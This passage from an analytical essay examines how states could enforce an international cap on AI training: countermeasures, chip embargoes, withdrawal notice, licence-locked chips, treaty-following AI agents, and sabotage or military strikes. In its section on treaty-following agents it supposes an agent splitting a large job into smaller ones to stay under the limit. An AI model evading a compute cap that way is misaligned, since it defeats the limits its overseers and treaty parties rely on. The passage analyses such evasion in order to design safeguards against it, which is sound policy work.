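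Countermeasures are more promising. Secretly exceeding the cap would radically change the position of every party that had kept to it, so all 31 others could probably claim to be injured, as under a disarmament treaty. They could then respond together without relying on the disputed right of uninjured states to take countermeasures. They would first have to announce their measures, offer to negotiate and demand that the suspect stop, all of which they could do in a day. If the suspected facility turned out to be used for something permitted, such as weather forecasting, they would themselves be in breach, unless the suspect had also violated a duty to admit inspectors.

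It is less clear what the United States and China could withhold from each other. If the accuser suspended its own cap, the suspect would lose its advantage, but both countries would then be racing. A trade war would hurt both. In 2025 Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which the United States reduced tariffs and China kept supplying rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and many other products, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American AI companies also rely on many data centre components from China. Whichever country made the accusation would have to expect retaliation.

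Economic pressure also works slowly. The United States and France took less than six weeks to agree on arbitration over Pan Am's flights, but that was a modest dispute between allies. Pressure on a great power could take years to change its policy, if it ever did. By then the suspected state would have a trained model, stored in a file that fits on a few hard drives. Even if it promised to delete the model, nobody could be sure that no copies remained. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties that increase in steps.

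### Withholding chips

Advanced chips offer a way to enforce a treaty, because a few suppliers can deny them to one country while selling to others. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

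The If Anyone Builds It draft bases its main reward and penalty on the supply of AI chips and chipmaking machines. Parties may normally sell AI chips to one another, but not to countries outside the treaty, and the agency tracks each shipment. Stricter rules apply to chipmaking machines, even among parties, and the agency must consider whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips. Only the agreement by Scher and his colleagues would also stop non-members from renting chips over the internet.

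If China were the suspect, the United States and its allies could cut off its supply of chips, but the United States has already used much of this threat by barring sales of its most advanced chips to China since October 2022. NDTV reports that Trump has been willing to let China buy Nvidia's somewhat older H200 chips, but that Beijing has avoided them to help its own manufacturers. Smugglers bring other chips into China through Southeast Asia, and Chinese firms have been able to rent the best American chips in data centres there. The American restrictions of November 2026 target these rentals.

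China's own chipmaking weakens the threat further. SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, produces AI chips for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines, although China is still behind in both quality and quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that, as a last resort, the parties could halt chip production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. But China would have to shut down the factories on its own territory, which it is unlikely to do if it already refuses to let inspectors into a single building.

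Denying chips to the United States would be harder still. China does not make the chips that American companies want, American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory deny supplies to either great power, but they rely on the United States for their security, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States at China's request.

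Even a complete embargo would leave a suspected state with the chips it already had, and it would need them for only a month to exceed the agreement's cap. Over several years, an embargo would limit how many more models the state could train and how many people could use them. It is therefore better at discouraging a long programme of cheating than at stopping a single training run.

The present controls also do little to reward good behaviour, because China faces them whatever it does. A treaty could let China buy better chips for use in monitored buildings as long as it complied, which would give it a reason to join and something to lose by cheating. But the United States would have to give up part of a policy that both Trump and some of his critics support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for cooperation with China on slowing AI but also for keeping the chip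 restrictions, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

Selling more chips to China would also give it more computing capacity if it later left the treaty, so the seller would want to know where the chips were. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that the American government could introduce in about a year. These check whether chips stay where the buyer said they would, who is really using them, and whether anyone uses them for a forbidden purpose. The paper is about export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

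### Leaving the agreement

The suspected state could also announce that it was leaving the agreement. Finke examined eight arrangements on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly specify how a single state may withdraw.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to catch up and started building, he argues, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it, so the notice period should be no longer than the fastest construction would take. Four months is fairly short, as about 72 per cent of 86 agreements in an earlier study required more.

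In the hypothetical case, four months' notice may be too short to protect the other parties. A member can use its data centres for permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, until its notice expires, and then use the same chips for a forbidden training run. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed the cap five months after giving notice. The other parties could prepare their own data centres, but they would have little time to persuade the departing state to stay.

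The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment under the agency's supervision. This would remove the advantage of leaving, but a state determined to train bigger models would probably not surrender its chips first. If it kept them, it would break a clear rule while still a member, and the others could respond before its notice expired. Governments that worry about being trapped might refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause. Finke thinks states will want a plausible way out, since their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

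He proposes a limit that lasts for a fixed period. During that time, a new organisation would decide when it would be safe to raise the limit, and a member could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Governments have less reason to cheat or leave early if they expect the limit to loosen when the danger falls. But companies that expect it to expire may spend the last months preparing for a race.

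### Chips that need a rival's permission

All the tools discussed so far leave a suspected state free to train AI while the other members decide what to do. Finke describes a more ambitious idea from the literature, in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them.

One version of such an agreement would use chips that run only with a current licence. Software inside each chip counts how much work the chip has done and stops it when the licence runs out, unless it receives a new licence with the right digital signatures. If American chips needed a Chinese signature every week, and Chinese chips an American one, a month-long forbidden run would need several renewals. A state that accused the other of such a run could demand an inspection and stop signing until it got one. It would not have to persuade other governments to impose sanctions, and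 withholding the signature would be lawful if the treaty allowed it.

This would also let each country shut down much of the other's economy. A government might refuse to sign because of a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, disabling hospitals and banks that used the chips. The treaty could require several members to object before the chips stopped, but then a country suspected of a violation could keep its chips running if it had enough allies among the members. It could also exempt clusters too small to break the cap, which would protect some ordinary users.

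The locks would have to withstand tampering by government engineers with the chips in their own laboratories. Millions of chips already in use were not designed for such a system, and a country that makes its own chips could leave the lock out. Finke does not assume that the shared keys will exist. Without them, he expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply. Under the earlier model of repeated cooperation, that may not be enough if cheating brings a lasting lead.

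### AI agents that refuse to help

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to follow instructions unless an action would violate a particular treaty. The proposal draws on existing methods for training models to follow written principles. If such an agent managed the computers in the building by the dam, it would refuse to start a run above the cap.

As AI does more of the work of developing AI, agents that refuse tasks the treaty forbids could become a real obstacle to a government that wants to breach it. The government would have to find people to do the work or train another agent without the restriction. The restriction might also prevent breaches that no senior official ordered, such as an agent splitting one large job into several small ones to stay under the limit. To recognise that this is a breach, the agent would have to interpret the treaty as well as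 read it.

It helps much less against a state that has decided to cheat. The state controls the agents and could replace them or give them false information about the size of the job. Other states would need to verify which agents it was using, and would face many of the same difficulties as with chips. The paper deals mainly with agents that states themselves deploy and leaves those of private companies for later, although companies do most frontier training. It also says that its legal and technical questions remain open. It suggests treating what such an agent does as the act of the state that deployed it, which would help an injured state in any case.

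### Sabotage and force

Article XII of the If Anyone Builds It draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. These may include sabotaging computers, seizing chips, or destroying data centres by military force. Except in emergencies, the party must first try other steps, such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians, and stop when the danger ends. The party decides alone whether to act, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

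The draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But training a model is not an armed attack, and the suspected state may not intend to harm anyone. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, saying it wanted to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

The draft allows such attacks even on countries that never joined or have left, which have not consented to them. Parties arguably consent by joining, but the Charter prevails over other treaties if they conflict. The draft forbids occupation and the use of protective action as a pretext, but these restrictions might not prevent abuse. The 1960 treaty that guaranteed the independence of Cyprus allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act with the sole aim of restoring the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on it when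 it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still in the north.

Some sabotage might be lawful. If the suspected state had actually broken the treaty, an injured party could argue that temporarily disrupting its computers was a countermeasure. The disruption would have to be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and mild enough not to count as force. Destroying the chips or the power plant would be much harder to defend.

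The threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate others through AI, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. Each state would expect its rivals to respond to such an attempt by sabotaging the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres away from cities and making clear which actions would bring which response.

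One advantage of their idea is that it needs no court, vote or consent from the suspected state. A government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance might well try to stop it, whatever the law said, and both sides are better off knowing that in advance.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness, because nuclear deterrence relies mainly on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. To enforce a cap on AI, a state would have to strike first, based on intelligence about activity inside a building. Suppose 5 per cent of suspicious projects break the cap, and the accuser's methods flag 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the accuser would flag 45 guilty ones and about 48 innocent ones, so more than half the alarms would be false. That error rate may be acceptable for ordering an inspection, but not for bombing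 a nuclear-armed country.

Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which reporters have traced to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. By Finke's figures, a state that still had chips could build another data centre in four to twelve months. Destroying a data centre would also not remove a trained model that the state had already copied elsewhere.

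A state that fears such an attack has good reason to put its chips underground or spread them over many small sites, where inspectors and satellites would struggle more to find them. If attacked, it might also retaliate. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be an armed attack by one nuclear power on another, and the victim could claim a right of self-defence that the attacker did not have.
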